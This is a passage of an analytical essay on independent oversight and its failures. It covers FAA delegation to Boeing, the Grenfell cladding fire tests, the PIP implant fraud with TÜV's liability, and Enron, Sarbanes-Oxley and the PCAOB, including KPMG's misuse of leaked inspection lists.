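The three explanations are compatible. Pressure to avoid cost and training gave Boeing staff a reason to play down MCAS, and some of them misled the FAA, which had too few experts to notice. The inspector general's office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough.

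### Protecting inspectors who work for the company

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit and can fine managers who interfere with the unit's work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The act also limits the delegation of new and critical design features until the FAA has checked assumptions about how pilots will respond. It protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

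These provisions address the MCAS failures quite directly, and the FAA's power to approve representatives partly restores the system it had before 2009. But the manufacturer still nominates them and pays their salaries. Two months after the act passed, the inspector general's office found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure adequate independence. It made 14 recommendations, two of which were still open in June 2026. One would update the rule that lets manufacturers certify a changed aircraft partly under older standards, as Boeing did with the MAX.

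The act also created an expert panel to examine ODA units. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through decisions about salaries and the order of furloughs. It also found a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety culture.

A fine for interference deters a manager who orders a representative to approve something. It does less to stop a manager from giving the representative a disappointing pay rise, which the manager can always attribute to something else. Representatives would be better protected if someone outside the company decided their pay and promotion, as happens when an outside organisation employs the evaluators it places inside a company. They also need a way to tell the FAA about concerns they haven't yet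 proved, such as the engineer's 2015 question about a single sensor.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated authority. In November 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. FAA employees then signed the certificates, but Boeing's representatives continued to do other work for the agency. The FAA needs a modest number of inspectors to sign off finished aircraft, but it would need thousands more people to replace Boeing's design engineers, so any threat to withdraw all of the company's authority is not very credible.

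FAA officials tried to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that they had based the 787 decision on three inspections.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug in the factory, and the company had no record of the work.

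This accident is poor evidence against delegated certificates, since FAA inspectors were signing the certificate for every new MAX when the aircraft left the factory. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft cannot easily see bolts behind a cabin wall. Better records and closer supervision on the production line would have been more likely to prevent the accident than changing who signed the certificate.

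From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that over eight months the agency's findings on production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of these certificates. It had already renewed the company's wider ODA authority for three years in May 2025. The July decision does not allow Boeing to approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own.

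The alternating weeks were a much better test than three inspections, because the same factory supplied the aircraft in both sets. But Boeing knew what it stood to gain and when the FAA was watching, whereas the Gujarat auditors did not know which of their readings would be repeated. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures for the two sets of weeks. The FAA says it will continue inspections and audits, and it could learn more by repeating a random sample of Boeing's certificate inspections without notice.

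### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that regulators delegated throughout a period when aviation had one of the best safety records of any industry. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. U.S. airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years.

Even the MAX case provides some support for delegation. Boeing's representatives raised the problems of the single sensor and repeated activation before the first crash, while the FAA's own engineers did not know enough to do so. Ending delegation might have removed the people who noticed. A manufacturer also has a strong commercial reason to build safe aircraft, as the MAX's 20-month grounding showed. That incentive failed here, perhaps because managers under daily schedule pressure did not think a crash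 was likely.

The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but it cannot show that delegation is the cause. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents, and no comparable country certifies complex airliners without delegating. The FAA also approved much of the fleet covered by the record before 2009, while it still appointed Boeing's representatives itself.

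Crashes are also too rare to reveal a bad design quickly. Suppose a new model makes 500,000 flights. At one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights, the expected number of crashes is 0.2. For a model ten times as dangerous, the expected number is two, but if crashes occur independently, there is still about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of having none. A regulator that relied on accident records could take a long time to identify such a model, and people would die before it did.

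The record therefore supports keeping delegation more than it supports how the FAA supervised it. A sensible division would leave routine findings to the company's representatives, who know the aircraft best, and have FAA engineers examine new systems that can override a pilot. The engineers would need to do enough of this work themselves to stay good at it.

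## Private certifiers of cladding and breast implants

Makers of cladding in Britain and of breast implants in France chose and paid private organisations to test or certify their products, an arrangement called the client-pays model. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, checked aircraft under a government regulator that could ground the planes. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people, and a public inquiry later found that a laboratory employee had helped a manufacturer hide how its insulation passed a fire test. The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, for years.

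### The testers behind Grenfell's cladding

Before the fire, builders had covered Grenfell Tower with aluminium panels that had a polyethylene core, fixed over plastic foam insulation. The panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast, and the foam contributed. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), one volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, explains how manufacturers obtained apparently independent approval for both.

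The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran the fire tests. It was a government agency until ministers privatised it in 1997, and for many years it was the only laboratory in the country that could test a full-scale cladding system. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) issued certificates that architects and building inspectors took as proof that a product met the rules. UKAS, the national accreditation body, accredited both and got most of its income from fees paid by the organisations it accredited. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, also ran a certification scheme.

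### A fire test with hidden boards

Official guidance called for insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall to be of "limited combustibility", which plastic foam is not. The main alternative was for the complete wall to pass a test under British standard BS 8414. The manufacturer had a full-scale section of wall built in the laboratory, where staff lit a fire at its foot and recorded temperatures at two heights. The wall could fail if the upper sensors recorded more than 600°C. A pass applied only to the exact combination of materials tested.

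Celotex, which made the insulation later used on Grenfell, wanted to compete with Kingspan, a rival that already sold its K15 foam widely for tall buildings. It needed a pass, and got one as follows:

1. On 14 February 2014 BRE tested a wall with Celotex's FR5000 foam behind fibre-cement panels 8 millimetres thick. Staff stopped the test after 26 of the planned 30 minutes because flames had risen over the top of the rig.
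2. Celotex switched to 12-millimetre panels and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, beside the upper sensors and at the top of the rig.
3. It covered these boards with 8-millimetre panels. The two layers came to 14 millimetres, so the surface stayed nearly level with the 12-millimetre panels around it. The thinner panels were ruby red and formed visible bands across the wall.
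4. Celotex commissioned no new drawings, so BRE's drawings still showed the design that had failed.
5. On 2 May 2014 the new wall passed.

Celotex's managers knew or should have known about the boards, because slides prepared for a senior meeting on 14 May listed them. Jonathan Roper, the product manager who wrote the slides, told the inquiry that his superior, Paul Evans, then asked him for a version that left out both the boards and the failed test. Evans did not remember asking but could not otherwise explain why Roper had made that version.

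Phil Clark, who ran BRE's burn hall, denied knowing about the boards. The panel concluded that he did know, and much of its evidence did not depend on anyone's memory. Clark had signed for the red panels. During the test his head camera recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time", although by his account Celotex had changed only one. The man who built the rig had not been told to hide anything from BRE. Roper emailed Clark to ask for photographs of the area where some of the boards were, a strange request if he was trying to deceive him. The evidence is circumstantial, but together it makes an innocent oversight hard to believe. The panel found no sign that Clark had anything to gain personally.

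### From test report to sales brochure

Clark's draft report omitted the white magnesium oxide boards and the red panels from its list of the wall's components, but it included a photograph of the half-dismantled rig that showed the boards. Celotex asked BRE to replace the photograph and gave a false reason. BRE kept it, and Celotex stopped asking because further pressure might have led BRE to correct the description. Two of Clark's colleagues reviewed the report, but neither asked about the white layer or the red panels. BRE issued it on 1 August 2014.

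A shorter report, which classified the wall as meeting the criteria, contained no photographs. BRE allowed clients to distribute it only in full, but Celotex prepared an abridged version for customers.

On 5 August Celotex launched RS5000 as a new product, although it was FR5000 under another name. In its brochures, Celotex described RS5000 as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". The company also warned, less prominently, that the test result covered only the listed components, but the list left out the boards. A designer who followed the list exactly would therefore have built a different wall from the one that passed.

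LABC certified RS5000 the same month. Its certificate reproduced wording from one of Roper's emails, including a typing error. On 27 August Celotex sent the certificate and the abridged report to Harley, the cladding contractor on Grenfell. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials, expert report says* reports that the test result stood until January 2018, when Celotex admitted "differences between the system as tested and the description of that system".

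### How close BRE and the BBA were to their clients

Other BRE employees had also helped clients. In 2004, one of them advised Kingspan on how best to meet the test criteria. After a disastrous test in 2007, BRE staff told Kingspan privately that its insulation had kept burning after the flame source was out. At Kingspan's insistence, they wrote in the report only that the system as a whole had failed.

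BRE argued that clients were free to decide what to test. That is reasonable, since a manufacturer may want to learn how an unusual wall behaves, but it does not excuse a report that describes a different wall. BRE could have recorded every delivery and compared the rig with the drawings. Its procedures required this comparison, but it did not train its burn-hall staff to read architectural drawings. It also had not trained Clark in what independence required of him.

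The BBA failed mostly by not investigating. Arconic, the maker of Grenfell's panels, sold flat sheets that fabricators either riveted to a frame or folded into hanging trays called cassettes. Grenfell had cassettes. Arconic had tested both forms in France in 2004 and knew from the results how the product would react to fire, but the BBA never obtained test evidence for cassettes. It certified the panels in 2008 after negotiating the wording with Arconic. Arconic's contract required it to supply information on request, but it ignored the BBA's requests when the BBA reviewed the certificate between 2013 and 2015. The BBA kept the certificate in force.

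The BBA was even more deferential to Kingspan. In its first two certificates for K15, it told designers considering the foam for a tall building to consult Kingspan, which let the manufacturer approve its own product. The panel accepts that Arconic and Kingspan deceived the BBA, but thinks robust checks would have prevented this.

### Why accreditation did not catch it

UKAS's policy was to assess each type of certification at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the BBA's scheme for wall and cladding products only once, in 2009. It had planned to watch a BS 8414 test at BRE every year from 2011 to 2016 but watched only one, in 2016. It rarely made unannounced visits.

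Checking BRE's files would have been a better way to find the underlying weakness than watching more tests. BRE had forms for recording components but did not normally use them, and an assessor could have found that in the records of almost any test. Watching more tests might not have exposed the hidden boards, because an assessor would have had to attend the test that used them. UKAS repeatedly criticised BRE's internal audits between 2012 and 2015, but it accepted a series of fixes without making BRE find out why the problems kept returning.

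UKAS was also lenient after the fire. In 2017 it sent a former BBA employee to lead its assessment of the BBA. He had left five years earlier, and UKAS's policy required a gap of only two years, but the gap did little good because the assessment covered years when he had worked there.

In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew several K15 test reports because the samples had not represented the foam it sold. UKAS found out five months later from a trade-press article. Its assessor then criticised BRE's records and audits and suggested that suspension might follow if the problems recurred. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him. UKAS later withdrew the milder report too, but the same assessor made many adverse findings at BRE's next assessment that summer.

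UKAS could suspend or withdraw accreditation but could not fine anyone or order a correction. Accreditation was also voluntary, so a certifier could operate without it if customers did not object.

### Was privatisation to blame?

The panel thinks privatisation damaged BRE's relationship with the government. Once BRE was a contractor, the department responsible for building rules told it to provide only the services it was paid for and not to volunteer policy advice. This silenced the people most likely to warn the department, which had no fire scientists of its own. The panel writes of BRE's tests for manufacturers that "Scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability."

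The clearest evidence of commercial pressure comes from the National House Building Council (NHBC), a private company that insures new homes and inspects building work. By 2013 its specialists knew that K15 was combustible and that Kingspan had tested it in only one type of wall. A surveyor warned that refusing it would cause a "major problem" with customers, and NHBC kept accepting it. Its building control manager eventually conceded that customers' likely reaction had influenced the delay. NHBC was much tougher on RS5000, which few builders had yet used. It suspected that Celotex had over-engineered the test wall, and by January 2015 it was refusing to accept the result. The panel sees an "irreconcilable tension between the requirements of regulation and the pressures of commerce" in private building control.

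Privatisation gave BRE a reason to please manufacturers, but public ownership would not have been enough, because public bodies can also be incompetent and poorly supervised. BRE was still a government agency in 1991, when it investigated a cladding fire at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool. The panel judged that investigation far from comprehensive. BRE learned from the fire that small-scale tests could not show how cladding would burn, but the panel found no sign that it had told the department. LABC belonged to the public side of building control, yet it adopted manufacturers' wording as readily as the BBA did, partly because the officials drafting its certificates did not understand the fire test.

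### The single regulator and the government's objection

The panel recommended that a single construction regulator take over functions scattered across government and industry, including product certification. It expected the regulator's certificates to become "pre-eminent in the market", which would leave private certifiers with a smaller role. It also wanted certificates to include all the supporting test results, and manufacturers to give the regulator a product's full testing history. Under that last requirement, Celotex would have had to disclose the test it failed in February 2014.

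In the UK government's formal reply to the Grenfell inquiry, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), ministers apologised for the state's failures. They accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *Government response to Grenfell Phase 2 Report*. They agreed to a single regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, because this would "create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that the regulator would have had to judge whether its own testing was adequate. The Construction Index's *Rayner rejects Grenfell inquiry's certification recommendation* calls the decision a reprieve for BRE and the BBA.

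The objection has some force. A regulator that has certified a dangerous panel will be reluctant to announce its mistake, and there may be no higher body that can make it do so. But the government's solution keeps the older conflict, in which the certifier needs the manufacturer's business. A public certifier separate from the regulator would avoid both conflicts, but it would be another public body that needs funding and expertise. Alternatively, the regulator could assign private certifiers to products and collect their fees, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

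By September 2026 most of the reform was still at the stage of proposals. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists what it has done:

- The existing Building Safety Regulator became a separate public body in January 2026, and its staff finished moving out of the Health and Safety Executive in June.
- On 9 July the government confirmed that it would bring forward a law to build the single regulator on this foundation. CIAT (2025), the professional body for architectural technologists, had reported that the new regulator was not expected before 2028.
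- A 2025 consultation paper proposed that certifiers and test laboratories must hold a licence from the national regulator and follow a statutory code, with stronger oversight by UKAS. A further paper on construction products followed in February 2026. Ministers were still considering the responses in September.
- The government intends to legislate for a general safety requirement for construction products "when Parliamentary time allows".

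Parliament had already passed the Building Safety Act in 2022. The Act lets people with an interest in a home sue a company whose misleading claims about a construction product helped make the home unfit to live in. This right is more useful against a manufacturer like Celotex than against a laboratory that neither makes nor sells the product.

### How PIP hid its silicone

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in the south of France in 1991. European law required breast implants to carry a CE mark, the maker's declaration that they met safety requirements. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and, later, its implant design.

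The approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier. PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and gave about ten days' notice of each. Mas told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV. The notice gave them time to remove the drums of industrial silicone and the related paperwork.

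Surgeons eventually reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. The French medicines agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. By then, around 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Hiding a drum is easier than hiding the arithmetic of a factory. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a company sells 100,000 implants a year and each holds 0.3 litres of gel. It needs

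100,000 × 0.3 = 30,000 litres

If a manufacturer used 30,000 litres of gel but its invoices show only 10,000 litres of the approved gel, the other 20,000 must have come from somewhere else. TÜV did not compare PIP's gel use with its invoices. PIP could have forged invoices as well, but they would not have matched the supplier's own sales records.

### What a certifier owes to patients

PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

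The EU court answered in February 2017. Under the 1993 directive on medical devices, a notified body "may" pay unannounced visits, so the court found no general duty to make them, to examine the devices or to look through business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but held that national law determines when a negligent certifier must compensate them.

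This gives certifiers some protection from being judged in hindsight, since they cannot investigate every client as a suspected criminal. But it also means that they must act on warning signs without having to check the records where they would be most likely to find them.

French and German courts then reached different results:

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| First rulings | A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. | Lower courts rejected Schmitt's claim. |
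| After appeals to the highest court | The Court of Cassation quashed the Aix ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. | The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no warning signs that TÜV had to act on. |
| Liability in principle | A negligent certifier can owe compensation to patients and distributors. | In 2020 the same court held, in a health insurer's case, that a certifier can be liable in tort, and sent the case back to a lower court. |

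By 2020 the two countries were closer on the law than the results suggest, and differed more on whether TÜV had been careless. TÜV argued throughout that it had followed the rules and was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. It was certainly a victim, but it could still have been negligent.

### Unannounced audits and the 2017 regulation

Without waiting for the courts, the European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made such visits compulsory but set the minimum at once every five years. Notified bodies may not tell the manufacturer their plans for these visits, and they must test a sample of devices. They must also make ordinary surveillance visits at least once a year.

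For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, surveillance now includes tests of essential materials. Where appropriate, the notified body must also compare the quantities of material bought or produced with the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. A lead auditor generally may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

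Even one surprise visit in five years would have had a good chance of finding the industrial gel, because PIP used it in daily production for years. A manufacturer that cheated for only a few weeks a year would be much harder to catch, and the comparison of quantities would be more useful there. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, so the regulation does more to help an honest certifier find fraud than to make a reluctant one look for it.

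### Would liability have helped?

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers both discovering a breach and reporting it. TÜV did not discover the breach. At BRE, the panel found that Clark knew about the boards and did not report them. A surprise visit to Celotex's factory would not have exposed the deception, because it took place in the laboratory with the tester present. Exposing it would have required someone independent of both BRE and Celotex to check the rig against the report.

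Liability to victims is a better remedy for TÜV's failure. Checking invoices takes a certifier time and may annoy its client, and without liability the certifier gains little by doing it. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total, and TÜV appealed. A risk of that size gives a certifier good reason to spend a few extra days on the accounts. But negligence depends on what the law expects a certifier to do, so liability is a weak incentive if the rules do not require it to check invoices. The threat of liability could also drive smaller certifiers out of the market or make them refuse risky products.

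Liability might have encouraged BRE's managers to train staff and compare rigs with drawings. It would have done less to deter Clark, who had no obvious personal stake in the result and whose employer would probably have paid any damages. Victims would also have had trouble proving that the false report caused their losses. The wall on Grenfell did not match even the false description, because its outer panels were aluminium and polyethylene instead of fibre cement. A claimant would need to show that an accurate report would have kept RS5000 off the tower and that different insulation would have reduced the harm.

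English courts have not ruled out such claims. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a ship classification society owed no duty to the owners of lost cargo. Three years later the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy did owe a duty to an injured passenger. The second case is closer to Grenfell because people were hurt, but the inspector had examined the aircraft that crashed, whereas BRE tested a wall in a laboratory and never inspected the tower.

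Criminal law can reach individuals who would not pay civil damages. The threat of prosecution might make an employee refuse to sign a false report, but prosecution is a slow way to correct a laboratory that is still testing other manufacturers' products. In 2024, police were investigating 19 companies and organisations and 58 individuals over the Grenfell Tower fire, and expected no charges before late 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*. On that timetable, any charges would come more than nine years after the fire.

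## Financial auditors and the board that inspects them

A company that sells shares to the public hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts, just as PIP hired and paid TÜV Rheinland. The United States kept this arrangement after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but it also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. Audit firms don't fund the board or appoint its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the members and approves the budget, so the PCAOB is more exposed to pressure from politicians than from the firms it inspects.

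### Why companies pay their own auditors

In Victorian Britain, shareholders often elected a fellow shareholder to check the directors' accounts. It made sense for the company to pay, because the shareholders owned it and shared the cost. If investors had to buy audits individually, each would be tempted to wait for someone else to pay for one. But as companies grew and their shareholders became more scattered, managers came to choose the auditor in practice.

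In 1933 the US Congress debated whether government auditors should check the accounts of companies that sold securities to the public. Arthur Carter, who led New York State's society of accountants, argued for private firms. When a senator asked him who audited the auditors, he replied, "Our conscience." Congress left the work to private firms. This gave the profession a guaranteed market, but each firm still had to compete for clients.

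### What Arthur Andersen knew about Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing. Over several years, Enron paid Andersen about $5.7 million for advice on partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, so Andersen was auditing deals it had helped to arrange.

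The most damaging deals involved entities called Raptors. Enron owned investments that might lose value, and the Raptors promised to cover the losses. Their main asset was Enron's own stock, so they could pay only while Enron's share price stayed high enough. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran a partnership that backed them and profited from it. An inquiry commissioned by Enron's board found that the Raptors had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

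David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account, knew that the company's accounting was aggressive. In notes for a 1999 meeting with directors, he wrote that many of its practices "push limits". Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal accounting experts, objected to parts of the partnership deals, but Duncan's team went ahead.

On 5 February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether the size of Enron's fees would make Andersen look less independent. One partner wrote in a record of the meeting that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and Andersen kept the client. Enron's audit committee, the group of directors responsible for the accounts, met Andersen a week later. Its members later told Senate investigators that nobody had raised these concerns. In March, Andersen removed Bass from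 Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

Andersen did not know everything. Enron could leave the Chewco partnership out of its accounts only if outsiders had put up at least 3% of the capital. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden a side agreement showing that they had not. But on the Raptors, Andersen's failure was mostly a failure to report, in DeAngelo's terms.

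Andersen's Houston staff shredded Enron papers in autumn 2001 as the SEC began to investigate. Enron went bankrupt that December, and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but Andersen had already lost its clients and most of its staff.

DeAngelo expected a large firm to be honest because it has so many other clients to lose. Enron supplied roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, so protecting it was a bad risk for the firm. Duncan had more reason to protect Enron, because his career depended on this one client and the harm from exposure fell mostly on colleagues who had never worked for it.

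### The remedies of 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted hiding billions of dollars in expenses. Companies still pay their own auditors under the act, but it changed who deals with the auditor on the company's behalf and what other services the company can buy from the auditor.

An audit committee of independent directors must now hire, pay and oversee the auditor, a structure similar to that of the White House Accord of 2026. This requirement was meant to stop executives from threatening to replace an auditor who challenged them. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company, as one member of Enron's committee did. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not ban donations like those Enron made to a cancer centre led by another member.

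The act also bans auditors from selling their audit clients several services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. The committee must approve most other work, such as tax advice, in advance. These limits reduce the fees an auditor stands to lose and how much of its own work it has to check. They do not stop a firm from consulting for companies it doesn't audit, some of which may become audit clients later.

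The partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to a colleague after five years. A new partner has no past judgements on that client to defend. But the firm keeps the client and its fees, so rotating partners does not reduce the firm's fear of losing them. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change audit firms as well, but it dropped the idea after opposition from business, the audit profession and the House of Representatives.

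Senior members of an audit team must also wait a year before taking one of the client's top finance jobs. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the client, and after taking it would know how former colleagues plan their tests.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced a system in which the big audit firms reviewed each other. Under that system, Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review about a month after Enron went bankrupt. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least once every three years. It can also write auditing standards and punish firms. Only two of its five members may be accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority.

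A levy on public companies and brokers pays for the board. The 2026 levy was $306 million, of which public companies paid $280.3 million, according to SEC (2026). Audit firms cannot cut off this money, nor can Congress through an annual vote, but the SEC must approve the budget and the levy each year.

### What a deficiency means

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random. The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of inspected audits with what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency. This means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence for it. The firm-by-firm results come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

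| Share of inspected audits with a deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, and 29 and 27 at the two smaller firms. Results elsewhere were worse. The board found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that audits of brokerage firms had a deficiency rate of 66% in 2025.

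The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own group, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. An auditor can skip a necessary check on accounts that happen to be accurate. The group also warns against using the results to rank firms, because the audits that inspectors choose may not be typical of a firm's work. These points are fair, but an audit opinion without enough evidence is of little use to an investor, even if it turns out to be right.

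The public also sees only part of what inspectors find. The reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, and criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. In March 2026 the PCAOB published more of an earlier report because a firm had not satisfied the board in time (PCAOB, 2026).

### Have inspections and rotation worked?

Falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that inspections work, because firms may learn what inspectors look for without auditing better. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign audit firms with clients listed in the United States, some of which the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments, including China's, refused access. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections became more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial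 controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that accept inspectors may differ in other ways, but firms learning to satisfy inspectors would not easily explain the finding, since it rests on what auditors told investors. China gave inspectors full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded to the inspection regime, which reached companies at different times depending on their auditor and financial year. Share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported earnings after a company's auditor came under the regime, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. This is evidence of independence in appearance, and only indirectly of better audits.

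Partner rotation has less evidence behind it. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB data and found no general decline in audit quality as a partner's time with a client lengthened, and little sign that a new partner improved it. New partners worked more hours, and fees were lower at first. Rotation is at best a minor safeguard, although the five-year limit could be preventing a problem that the data cannot show, by replacing partners before they become too close to a client.

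### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

PCAOB inspections resemble the Gujarat back-checks and likewise depend on auditors not knowing which of their work will be examined. KPMG, which had been doing worse in inspections than its rivals, found out which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had led inspections at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). He brought confidential files with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. Prosecutors alleged that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. A second PCAOB employee also moved to KPMG, and a third, who was hoping for a job there, passed on lists for the next two years. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to go back over the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived.

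In early 2017 a KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the list and reported it. The firm told the authorities and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six former KPMG and PCAOB staff in January 2018. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million to settle. The settlement also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams.

The one-year wait in Sarbanes-Oxley applies to auditors who join their clients, and no similar rule kept Sweet from joining KPMG. A waiting period would have made his list for 2015 useless, but it would not have stopped the employee who leaked while still at the PCAOB and looking for a job. Choosing audits later and showing the list to fewer people would have protected it more directly. The PCAOB could not stop hiring from the firms or losing staff to them, because few other people know how to inspect the audit of a multinational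 bank.

### Who can dismiss the board

Congress originally let the SEC remove PCAOB members only for serious misconduct or failure to do their job, and the president was thought to need a similar reason to remove an SEC commissioner. A small Nevada audit firm sued after PCAOB inspectors criticized its work. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The Court struck down the board members' protection, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will, but left the PCAOB otherwise unchanged.

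Both parties have since used the SEC to change the board's membership. The SEC replaced all five members in 2017 and 2018 under President Trump's first SEC chairman. In 2021, under President Biden's SEC chairman, it dismissed the PCAOB's chairman and looked for replacements for the other members.

In 2025 some Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB. The House passed a tax and spending bill that would have given the board's duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at the request of the new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members, leaving George Botic, the acting chair, as the only member from the previous board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY (SEC, 2026). He retired in 2019, and the law requires a chair who has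 practised as an accountant to have been out of practice for five years.

The SEC also cut the board's budget from about $399 million for 2025 (Crenshaw, *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB’s 2025 Budget*) to $362.1 million for 2026, when the chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than in 2025.

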